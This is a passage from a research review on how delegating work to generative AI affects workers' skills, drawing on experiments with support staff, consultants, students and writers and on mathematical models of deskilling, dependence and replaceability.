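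Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, used a task much more like the analyst's. Their 1,174 participants, adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45, received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources of information, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI, including one about its root cause.

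People who had used AI wrote much better replies and did no worse than the others on the follow-up questions. Those with less education did slightly better. This counts against the idea that using AI on a task always leaves people understanding it less. But the follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so participants could do well by remembering the AI's diagnosis. Cruces and colleagues did not intend these questions as a general test of skill.

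The researchers then divided the AI users by how much they relied on the AI and how much time and effort they put in. People who relied heavily on AI wrote strong replies even with little effort, but their follow-up scores were substantially higher only if they also sustained their effort. This is what the claim would predict about the analyst and the colleague, whose reports look alike although only the colleague could explain the sales figures without help. But participants chose how hard to work, and conscientious people may remember more with or without AI.

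A game experiment is also ambiguous. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had AI help with 100 who did not. The AI users finished a round holding an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for the others. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher than the other players rated theirs. Among the AI users, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it. This could be because delegation stopped them from learning the game, or because weaker players followed the AI's advice more closely.

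Some trials found better results for AI users. In one by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan summarises, people who had an AI assistant did better on later tests without it, but those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

### Longer periods of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while the analyst writes a report every month. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui with 120 participants. Those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied in the traditional way. This suggests the harm can last beyond the first few minutes, although the experiment again concerns people learning new material.

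Repeated use of AI does not always lower unaided performance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a ten-session trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17, some of whom trained with an AI system that could write code. Those with AI did far better than the others during training, and scored about the same on an immediate test without it (61.3%, against 62.9% for the others). With so few participants, the trial could have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

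Researchers studying longer periods have to rely on records of what people chose to do. Fan cites Yao's study of competitive programmers, where signs of reliance on AI during practice predicted smaller skill gains for people who used AI as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used it as a complement. Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, students on a learning platform spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests. Both studies fit the claim that delegating work to AI hinders learning, but the people who delegated may also have been less interested in learning.

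### Agents that do the whole task

Users of the chat tools in these experiments still had a fair amount to do. Shen and Tamkin's developers had to decide what to ask, move the answer into their program and run it, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. An agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, can edit the files directly and return finished work after one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, because even composing a question takes some thought.

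*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most experiments to randomly assigning delegation, because its two tools left users with very different amounts of work. In the experiment, 54 computer science students were asked to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses, using tools based on GPT-4.1. A randomly chosen group had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

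The students with the agent built more accurate sites in less time. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot users when they answered questions about their own code without looking at it. The students did not know they would be asked these questions, so they had little reason to study code that already worked. One student who rarely reviewed the agent's changes knew that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

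The students then had to add features to their sites with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better than the others. But they had started with better code, and when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the agent users did worse. The adjusted comparison is less reliable than the original one, because the quality of the starting code was a result of the tool. For an employer who cared only about getting the new features, the agent users' weaker understanding had not yet led to worse results.

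Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully also tended to understand it better. Six students who accepted changes automatically answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for seven who approved each file separately. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming test before the task, and they still scored below the chatbot users' average. Approving work piece by piece may therefore not give someone as good an understanding of it as writing it themselves.

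Experienced developers can also finish work they do not understand. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten who used the coding agent GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar application. For eight of them, the quality of the result matched how well they could explain it. Of the other two, one produced code that passed most of the tests but could not explain it, while the other's code passed few tests but was explained well. With ten people and no comparison group, the study cannot show how often developers finish work they do not understand.

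None of these researchers recorded whether participants later lost pay or their jobs. But Balepur and colleagues' experiment shows one way an agent could make workers look more interchangeable. Among the chatbot users, students who knew more about web programming built more accurate sites, but among the agent users that knowledge made no detectable difference. Someone who saw only the agent users' finished sites could not have told the experts from the novices. The more knowledgeable students still understood their code better, but the researchers had to ask them about it to learn this.

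## When working with AI leaves people more skilled

Using AI does not always make people less skilled. People who have worked with AI sometimes do better without it than people who never had it. This happened in experiments with cover letters, and there is weaker evidence of it from a software company whose AI assistant for support staff occasionally broke down. Consultants did far better data science work with AI, but showed no sign of having learned anything. Most of these people still did part of the task themselves, though, unlike an analyst who forwards a sales report that AI wrote.

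### A customer-support assistant trained on the best workers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. The worker could send, edit or ignore these suggestions, which customers didn't see. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer, so it favoured the way the best workers asked questions and calmed customers.

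The company gave the assistant to 1,636 workers, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. They started at different times because only two people ran the compulsory training and the company had bought a limited number of licences. This let the researchers compare how a worker's output changed after getting the assistant with how output changed over the same months among workers without it. After allowing for experience, they found that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.

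Managers chose who trained first, so the estimate would be too high if they had picked workers who were about to improve anyway. But the estimated gain was larger when the researchers used the date a worker's team started instead of the worker's own date. The company had also run a small randomised pilot, in which the 22 workers given the assistant improved by a similar amount. The records did not identify the pilot's control group, so the researchers had to compare those 22 with other colleagues.

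The gains varied widely with skill and experience. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth got no faster and had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Workers with more than a year's experience got no faster either. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start were solving about 2.5 problems an hour after two months. Workers without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

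Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best workers' habits to the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in meaning between the strongest and weakest workers' messages rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it, and the weaker workers' writing changed more. The researchers call this only suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also change what workers wrote. The assistant also saved more time on problems a worker had seldom met (15%) than on familiar ones (10%), as one would expect if it supplied knowledge the worker lacked.

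Weaker workers may also follow more of the AI's advice. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the lowest-performing fifth of workers followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. At the American company, workers of all skill levels followed its AI's suggestions about equally often.

### What workers could do during outages

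Workers may have been faster with the assistant only because they copied its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether they had learned anything by looking at software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and left many workers without suggestions. They measured the length of each chat because they had no chat-by-chat record of whether the worker solved the problem.

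While the assistant was running, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before the worker had it. During outages they were 15% to 25% shorter, although these estimates were imprecise. Workers who experienced an outage a month after getting the assistant were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who experienced one after three months were faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had closely followed the assistant's suggestions in their first month. Those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

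This is weaker evidence than a randomised test of unaided skill. Outages were rare and may not have been random, so the affected chats may have been easier. Workers also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn. A shorter chat also doesn't prove that the customer got a good answer. But unlike most of the experiments, this evidence comes from months of real work.

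The support workers who accepted more of the AI's output seem to have learned more. This is weaker evidence against the claim about the analyst than it first appears, because a worker who sends a suggested reply has handed over only one message in the conversation and still has to read the customer's response and decide what to do next. Even on ordinary days, the assistant offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so all the workers regularly had to write replies without it.

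The workers' new skill did not necessarily make them harder to replace. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant, so a newcomer could take over sooner. The researchers had no data on wages or hiring, so they could not tell whether the company took advantage of this. Employers in MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) hoped AI would let novices quickly gain abilities that might otherwise take years.

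### Practising cover letters with AI

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested learning directly in three randomised experiments with adults recruited online. Participants first edited a badly written cover letter, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and "make reading easy". Next, some practised on another letter with access to an AI tool that instantly rewrote the text according to these principles, while others practised in some other way or not at all. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

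GPT-4o scored the letters, and its scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. Other people, without knowing how the writers had practised, chose which letter in each pair was more likely to earn an interview. The table gives the AI users' lead in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A lead of 0.38 puts the average AI user ahead of about 65% of the other group.

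| Compared with practising with AI | People in experiment | AI users' lead in quality | Chosen for interview: AI users | Chosen for interview: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 2,238 | 0.47 | 54% | 47% |
| Practising alone | 2,238 | 0.38 | 54% | 50% |
| Google Search | 2,997 | 0.46 | 51% | 47% |
| Feedback from professional editors | 2,997 | 0.20 | 51% | 51% |
| Practising alone (repeat) | 2,003 | 0.34 | 51% | 47% |
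| Only reading an AI-written example | 2,003 | None detectable | 51% | 52% |

In the first experiment, the AI users learned more than people practising alone, even though they typed about a quarter as much and finished slightly sooner. Their lead was just as large the next day. When asked to predict the result, most of a separate group of 150 people expected practising alone to teach more.

Nearly all the AI users (95%) edited the AI's version, but they don't seem to have learned from the editing. In the last experiment, people who could only read an AI-written letter learned as much as those who used the tool. On this task, then, someone who had the AI write the whole letter and read it carefully would probably have learned something too.

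The comparison favoured AI in two ways. The tool followed the same five principles that the scoring rewarded, so participants saw an example of writing that would score well. The human judges, who did not score by those principles, saw a smaller advantage, and none over the professional editors. Practising alone was also a weak alternative, since people who did so wrote no better a day later than those who had not practised. Lira and colleagues add that participants used the AI only once, and that repeated use might bring smaller gains or even losses.

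### Data science by consultants who could not code

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from spring 2024 in which 487 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked outside their field. Each consultant completed two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were cleaning data with Python code, answering questions about statistics and predicting football results. One group had GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The other group was trained to use Google and the websites that programmers normally consult. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

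The consultants with AI scored 49 percentage points higher than the others on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On coding they came within 14 points of the data scientists' average, while the consultants without AI fell 63 points short. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, and the AI users did no better than the others. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own account of the trial, emphasizes how much more the consultants could do, but that gain depended on keeping the tool.

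The AI users did no worse on the five questions either, so the trial is evidence that they didn't learn, not that they lost skills. Five questions are a coarse test, and the researchers did not show that the consultants without AI had learned anything. Still, the AI users had not simply handed over the work. The designers had built the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own, and users had to contribute at several steps. Evidently, people can work actively with AI and produce good work without learning much.

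The experience also didn't teach them where AI fails. Afterwards, the AI users were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the others that ChatGPT could solve four problems that were beyond its ability. That misplaced confidence could matter more than forgetting some Python for the analyst's colleague, who relies on spotting the AI's mistakes.

### Why some uses of AI teach and others do not

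Fears about earlier tools often proved exaggerated. The two reviews favourable to calculators date from 1986 and 2003. Margondai and colleagues also cite a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults. In that review, people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but this may be because people in better mental shape use more technology. These results are only a rough guide to AI that can also take over the reasoning.

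Good examples seem to help most when people can see from the finished product what makes it good, as they can with a clear cover letter. Lira and colleagues point out that the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem often does not show how to reach it, which may be why students with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on their later exam. A sales report shows some of what makes it good, but not all. The analyst could pick up a better structure and clearer phrasing by reading the AI's reports, but would not see which other explanations for a fall in revenue the AI had considered or missed.

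Asking an AI to explain its reasoning can give a worker some of what the finished product leaves out. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes in more detail the trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, as did the high-scoring developers who questioned the AI about its code, so asking for explanations may not have caused the larger gain.

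*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that acting on the advice and seeing the result could explain why the support workers learned and the mathematics students did not. A support worker who tries a suggested question finds out within minutes whether it helped, while the analyst may hear about a wrong explanation months later or never. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying only the feedback, and it doesn't account for the people who learned from reading a cover letter without acting on anything.

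Expecting to work unaided may also give people a reason to remember. The support workers knew that the assistant would often give them no help. The students who built web games with an AI agent did not know they would be questioned about the code. But the developers who learned a new library had been told about the quiz, and those with AI still scored lower than those without it. The expectation is probably not enough unless people also have time and some pressure to learn.

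Instruction may also explain part of the difference. Participants in the cover-letter experiments had just learned the principles that the AI then applied, while the BCG consultants had been trained to prompt ChatGPT, not to do data science. People learn more easily from an example when they already know what it illustrates. The letter-writers were also tested on the task they had practised, while the consultants answered general questions.

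### Designs that make people think first

Having people do some of the thinking before the AI answers may help them keep their skills. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, review two studies that support this. In one, students who had to produce ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first but improved most on a later task without it. In the other, by Zhi and colleagues, people doing office-style tasks thought more critically and remembered more of the material if they began without unrestricted AI, provided they had enough time.

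In a less encouraging trial with a longer delay, 552 American adults practised judging health claims (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026). Some saw the AI's answer first, while others saw the evidence first and made an initial judgement. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. Those who had started with the evidence did no better and, if anything, slightly worse. The AI's answers were always correct in this trial, so people who relied on them during practice were never misled. The two groups also received different amounts of feedback, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of making a judgement first.

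Withholding answers does not always help. The guided mathematics tutor avoided the harm that the unrestricted chatbot caused, but *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a trial in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations. Restricted access raised them by 0.13, a gain that could have been due to chance.

Employers and hospitals can also limit when people use AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists several ways to do this: keeping some settings free of AI, requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before giving someone access, granting access in stages, and having people commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These descriptions don't include measurements of how much skill the limits preserve.

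The colonoscopy studies give some indirect, conflicting evidence on whether regular unaided cases help doctors keep their skills. The Japanese and Polish doctors all kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell. If AI caused that fall, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

### A scaffold for planning before writing

Kewenig and colleagues tested a gentler approach, in which the user plans the text and the AI writes it. Their 297 American participants each wrote two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half had a scaffold, a set of on-screen panels that appeared before the AI produced a draft. The panels had questions about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide up the analysis, with options that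 changed to suit the request. Everyone wrote the second brief with the AI but without the panels.

| | With scaffold on first brief | Without scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 min | 16.4 min |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 min | 10.6 min |
| Mental load on first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Recalled first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

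The scaffold improved the first brief by about 0.3 standard deviations and the second by about 0.2. An AI judge scored the briefs. Human raters read a fifth of them and saw larger improvements. People who had used the panels also gave the AI clearer instructions on the second brief, so they seem to have picked up a habit of planning. They spent no more time on that brief than the other participants did.

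The AI helped with both briefs, so this did not test unaided writing. People got better at directing an AI, which employers may value but which would not help an analyst who had to work without one. The memory test was also easy. People only had to recall the topic of each brief, and answers that mixed up the two still counted. Only 159 people returned for it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. People wrote both briefs in the same session, so nobody knows whether the better planning would last for weeks.

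Participants rated the AI as less helpful with the scaffold and felt less in control of it, even though their briefs were better. Many planned very little when left to themselves. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted in the wording of the task as their instruction to the AI, despite a £20 bonus for the best work. Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline such tools when they are optional. An employer could require them, but would have to pay for the extra minutes, and some of the benefit of a more skilled worker might go to the worker's next employer.

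## Models of how delegation changes skill and output over time

The experiments so far are too short to show what happens to an analyst who gives AI part of the monthly sales report for ten years, so several researchers have tried to work it out with mathematical models. These models can show when a sensible worker or employer would accept a loss of skill, and how much that loss would eventually reduce output. They can't prove that delegation erodes skill, because the researchers assume it does when they build them.

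### Output, skill and AI use

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a single worker over time. The worker or a manager chooses how much of the work to give to AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| S | Skill, measured by what the worker produces without AI | Starts at 1 |
| S̄ | Potential, the highest skill the worker can reach | 1 |
| u | AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything) | To be chosen |
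| α | Output that AI adds whoever uses it | 1 |
| β | How much AI's contribution depends on the user's skill | 1 |
| γ | How quickly the gains shrink as use increases | 1 |
| κ | How fast skill grows with practice and fades without it | 0.3 a year |
| δ | Discount rate, or how much less future output counts | 0.1 a year |

The worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

Output combines the worker's own contribution, which shrinks as AI takes over, with the AI's contribution. People hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further increase in AI use brings a smaller gain.

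Caosun and Aral give drafting reports from a template as an example of high α and low β. A senior partner gets only slightly more out of AI on this task than a first-year associate. Strategy work for clients has low α and high β, because AI produces little of value unless the user knows what to ask. When β is 1, AI's skill-dependent contribution makes up for the work the person no longer does. Output is then S + αu − γu², so AI gives everyone the same boost.

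Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S].

Skill moves towards the worker's potential multiplied by the share of the work they still do without AI, so the skill of someone who gives AI half the work moves towards half their potential. With κ at 0.3, the gap between their current skill and that level halves in about 2.3 years. A worker who stopped using AI would regain half of the lost skill in the same time.

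### A gain that turns into a loss

Suppose the analyst starts with full skill, chooses their own AI use and knows exactly how fast their skill will fade. The marginal gain in output from using AI is 1 − 2u, which starts at α = 1 and falls as use rises. Each unit of AI use also reduces future output through missed practice. The present value of that loss is κS̄/(δ + κ), or 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 with these numbers. The analyst does best where the gain equals the loss, at 1 − 2u = 0.75, and so gives AI an eighth of the work (u = 0.125).

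| Year | Skill | Output with AI | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Long run | 0.875 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In Caosun and Aral's model, an analyst's output rises by 11% when they start using AI but falls below its old level after about seven years. From then on, the analyst produces slightly less with AI than if they had never used it, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss.

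Adopting AI is still rational for the analyst, because the gains come first and the later losses are small. At a discount rate of 0.1, output seven years away counts about half as much as output today. The extra output of the first seven years is worth 0.21, and all later losses are worth 0.06. The total discounted value is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI. Even with no discounting, the analyst's cumulative output would stay above what it would have been without AI for almost 27 years. Telling the analyst about deskilling would therefore not change the decision, because the analyst already takes it into account.

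The result depends heavily on how good the AI is. These are the outcomes for different values of α, with everything else the same:

| Output AI adds (α) | AI use chosen | Output at first | Long-run output | Long-run skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.86 | 1.23 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

When AI is more productive, the analyst uses it more and loses more skill, but long-run output falls below its starting level only in a middle range of AI productivity, where α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Caosun and Aral suggest that entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting falls in this range, and that full automation is worthwhile for data entry. They offer these examples as illustrations and did not measure either one.

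### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral say a worker is in the "augmentation trap" when the worker's total discounted value from the day AI arrives is lower than it would have been without AI. A worker who controls their own use of AI and foresees the consequences never falls into the trap, because they could always choose not to use it. The analyst in the example ends up less productive, but their total discounted value is still higher than it would have been without AI.

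A manager who expects to move on in three years cares less about later output than a worker planning a ten-year career. Caosun and Aral give the manager a discount rate of 0.33 and the worker a rate of 0.10. In their illustration, where α is 0.8 and β is 1.3, the manager sets AI use at 0.26, while the worker would have chosen 0.14. As a result, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

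With γ at 1, the manager's choice leads to overuse but not yet to a trap. The worker's total is about 10.07 under the manager's choice and 10.25 under the worker's own, both above the 10 they would get without AI. In the earlier analyst example, a three-year manager would also set use at about 0.26, but the analyst's total would be 9.97, just inside the trap. A manager who cared only about today's output would set the analyst's use at 0.5. Output would rise to 1.25 and then fall to 0.75, for a total of 8.75.

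A worker can also fall into the trap when their manager is as patient as they are, if their skill has value to them outside the job. A software engineer in a city with many employers can take their skill elsewhere, but their current employer has no reason to count that benefit. In the worked example, AI use of 0.125 raises the analyst's total by only 0.16. That gain disappears if each unit of skill is worth more than about 0.17 a year to the analyst in other ways, such as better outside offers.

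Both versions of the trap require a manager who can impose AI use through orders, output targets or workflow design. Sometimes the worker is the impatient one, for example when a promotion depends on this quarter's results.

Early output figures don't show whether there is a problem, because output rises at first whether or not it later falls. Caosun and Aral recommend regularly testing workers without AI and asking them to explain their reasoning. On the Tuck School of Business' *All Knowledge in Practice*, two researchers who helped develop a related model of fading expertise also advise leaders to test whether their people can still spot errors.

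### When novices and experts move apart

If β is below 1, AI partly replaces the user's skill, so less skilled workers gain more from it. They use it more and lose more skill, which gives them reason to use it even more. Experts gain little, keep practising and improve. Caosun and Aral show that this feedback can permanently split a workforce, with people below some threshold losing all their skill and people above it reaching their full potential.

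In their illustration, potential is 5, α is 2.5, β is 0.3 and the threshold is about 1.67. A worker with a skill of 1 who maximises current output gives AI 90% of the work, which pulls their skill down towards 0.5. A worker with a skill of 3 gives AI only 20%, and their skill rises towards 4. As each worker's skill changes, so does their use of AI, and the gap between their skills widens.

However, that threshold applies to people who consider only current output. Someone who looks further ahead would often choose differently. At the discount rate of 0.1 that Caosun and Aral list for this illustration, a complete beginner would produce a total discounted value of 25 by practising without AI and 15 by delegating everything. A manager with a three-year horizon would instead prefer delegation, with a value of about 4.5 compared with about 3.5 for practice. These numbers therefore support the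 split only if the decision-maker is short-sighted. They come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which Caosun and Aral have since revised, as Catrinescu notes in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

The support workers at the American software company don't fit the prediction well. The least skilled gained most from the AI assistant, as they would with β below 1, but those who followed its suggestions closely seem to have learned from it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves out cases where using AI builds skill.

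### How early reliance leads to more reliance

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people as drifting towards whatever has been giving better results. It doesn't assume that they calculate the discounted value of their skill, which people rarely do before using a chatbot. Each task goes entirely to the person or entirely to the AI, so the model covers wholesale delegation but not engaged use.

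Two quantities change together: the person's skill θ and the share of tasks they delegate, p. The AI's skill is a, and all three range from 0 to 1. The equations are

change in skill = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = k·p(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, skill rises with practice on the tasks a person keeps and falls through forgetting, which has strength Δ. In the second, delegation grows when the person's errors are larger than the AI's and shrinks when they are smaller. The factor k sets how quickly people adjust.

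Suppose two workers and the AI all have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2, as in Huang and Vishnoi. One worker delegates 30% of tasks and the other 40%. The worker who delegates 30% still practises enough to improve slightly, soon outperforms the AI, and so delegates less and practises more, eventually reaching full skill and delegating nothing. The worker who delegates 40% forgets slightly faster than they learn. Once the AI looks better, they delegate more, and they end up with no skill, delegating everything. For workers of this skill, the dividing line between the two outcomes is delegating one third of tasks.

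If both workers had kept their delegation shares fixed, their skills would have settled at 0.54 and 0.43, a modest difference. The outcomes are extreme because each worker adjusts how much they rely on AI in response to their results. The threshold between the outcomes also depends on starting skill, so a beginner can end up with the worse one while delegating much less than an expert.

Better AI lowers the limit. If the AI's skill rose to 0.7, the limit for these two workers would be below 18%, and both would end up fully dependent. When Huang and Vishnoi let people also learn from the AI's output, there were still two separate outcomes, but the worse one was no longer zero skill. More people ended up with the better outcome if they cut their reliance faster after the AI did badly.

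Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts worse than the AI and delegates some tasks will eventually do worse than they would have without it, though the gap closes again for those on the better side. This result relies on the strong assumption that, with enough practice, everyone reaches perfect skill and overtakes the AI. On a task where AI is better than any person could become, giving up practice would not lower the quality of the work, but it would still leave the worker unable to do the task alone.

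*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) adds people's tendency to copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. If unaided expert work is worth 1, a group of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone relies on AI, the group may keep using it even if the value of AI-assisted work falls far below 1. In one case, where skills change five times more slowly than people reconsider how they work, the group returns to unaided work only when AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32.

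The gap is so wide because anyone who goes back to working alone starts with almost no skill. They look unsuccessful to their colleagues, and many give up before they recover their skills. A return to working alone depends on how fast people relearn, not how fast they forgot. A period of cheap AI could therefore leave an office dependent on it even after prices rise again.

### Skill as an investment by the employer

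An employer may have its own reasons to keep people practising. *Managing the Human Fallback* presents a two-period model in which a firm decides how much work to route through each worker, who is less productive than the AI when the AI functions. Routing more work through the worker therefore lowers output now but leaves the worker with more fallback skill later.

The researchers separate improvements in AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from improvements in its reliability (how often it functions). Higher reliability makes a worker's fallback skill less valuable because the firm needs it less often. If AI fails in 10% of cases, the firm loses only 1% of the workload when a worker's fallback skill drops by 0.1.

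A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, as Bainbridge warned. With the learning and forgetting rates in one illustration, a worker must stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 86% if it fails 10% of the time.

If workers can't move to another employer, the firm engages the least skilled most, though it doesn't want them to become experts. They have the most to learn, so each hour of practice adds more skill, and raising their skill from a low level adds less to the wage bill. In the case the researchers plot, where the AI's capability is 0.5, the firm's target for fallback skill works out at about 0.25. The firm fully engages workers below about 0.22 and doesn't engage those above about 0.29, because they will still be good enough after their skills have faded.

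Firms that compete for workers have a second reason to involve them in tasks. The researchers assume that pay for a given level of skill is the same everywhere, so a firm can attract people only by offering work that builds their skill. This competition favours workers just below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly, because they are nearly as good as the AI. They also care more about improving, because each extra unit of skill raises pay more at higher skill levels.

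An analyst who is nearly as good as the AI might keep the interesting part of the sales report at a firm worried about losing staff, but just forward AI output at a firm that isn't. A weaker analyst might have the opposite experience. Whether analysts delegate the work or stay engaged in it would then depend more on the employer's situation than on their diligence.

Competition between employers can also reduce training. If workers give little weight to skill when choosing a job, firms train them less than a single employer would, because a worker may leave and take the skill along. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about general skill, which is worth as much to other employers. In one numerical example, two identical firms adopt opposite policies. One trains its workers, while the other trains nobody, later benefits from the first firm's training, and earns more per worker (7.73,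 against 7.47).

In this model, a firm with mobile workers engages them more when its AI is more capable, because people can learn more from a better system. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, which may be highest when the AI usually works but occasionally fails.

### From lost output to lost jobs

The numbers in these models are illustrative. Huang and Vishnoi state that their model is not calibrated to human behaviour. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) objects that smooth equations for skill loss ignore the fact that many factors in adopting AI can be random.

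Researchers know little about how fast people lose skills, for example. Caosun and Aral set the forgetting rate κ at 0.3, which means a worker who delegated everything would lose about 7% of their skill in three months. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth in roughly that time, even though they still did most of each examination themselves. Either skill can fade much faster than Caosun and Aral assume, or much of the Polish decline was not lost skill, since detection rates don't measure skill directly.

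Caosun and Aral's equations also don't support the contrast between the analyst who delegates and the colleague who stays engaged. Skill in their model depends only on how much people use AI, so a critical user loses as much skill as a careless one at the same level of use. Engaged use appears as a higher β, which makes AI more worthwhile for a skilled person. If α stays at 0.8 and β rises from 1 to 1.3, long-run AI use rises from 0.025 to 0.14 and long-run skill falls from 0.975 to 0.86. Caosun and Aral recommend working methods that raise β, such as having law associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. Many of these methods also lower α, which brings AI use back down. But the skill equation leaves out any protection that comes from thinking harder while using AI.

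Neither of these two models includes job loss. Caosun and Aral measure output and the worker's welfare but leave out wages, dismissal and bargaining power. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, employing the worker is always profitable, so the firm decides only how much to involve them.

Caosun and Aral's output figures nevertheless suggest what an employer might gain from a replacement. After many years, the analyst in the worked example produces 0.98. A newcomer with full skill and the same AI would produce 1.11, about 13% more, until their skill faded too. Hiring and training costs could easily cancel out this temporary gain. With the most productive AI in the earlier table, the analyst ends up delegating everything and producing 2, twice as much as without AI. The analyst would then be at their most replaceable, because anyone else with no skill would also produce 2 and the employer could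 hire someone cheaper without losing output.

Catrinescu extends the model to a whole firm with a fixed amount of work, which needs fewer workers if AI makes each one more productive. Catrinescu assumes that full adoption raises the output of junior staff by 49% on tasks that rely on documented knowledge, and that of senior staff by 19% on tasks that rely on experience. If the split between the two kinds of task stays the same, the firm needs 33% fewer juniors and 16% fewer seniors. Higher productivity alone produces these cuts, even if no worker loses any skill.

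## What decides whether a worker can be replaced

Whether AI makes a worker easier to replace depends on how much of the employer's loss when that worker leaves comes from the skill AI has taken over. Campero's programmers became easier to replace without forgetting anything, while the accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks by hand apparently remained useful as long as their software worked.

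### General and firm-specific skill

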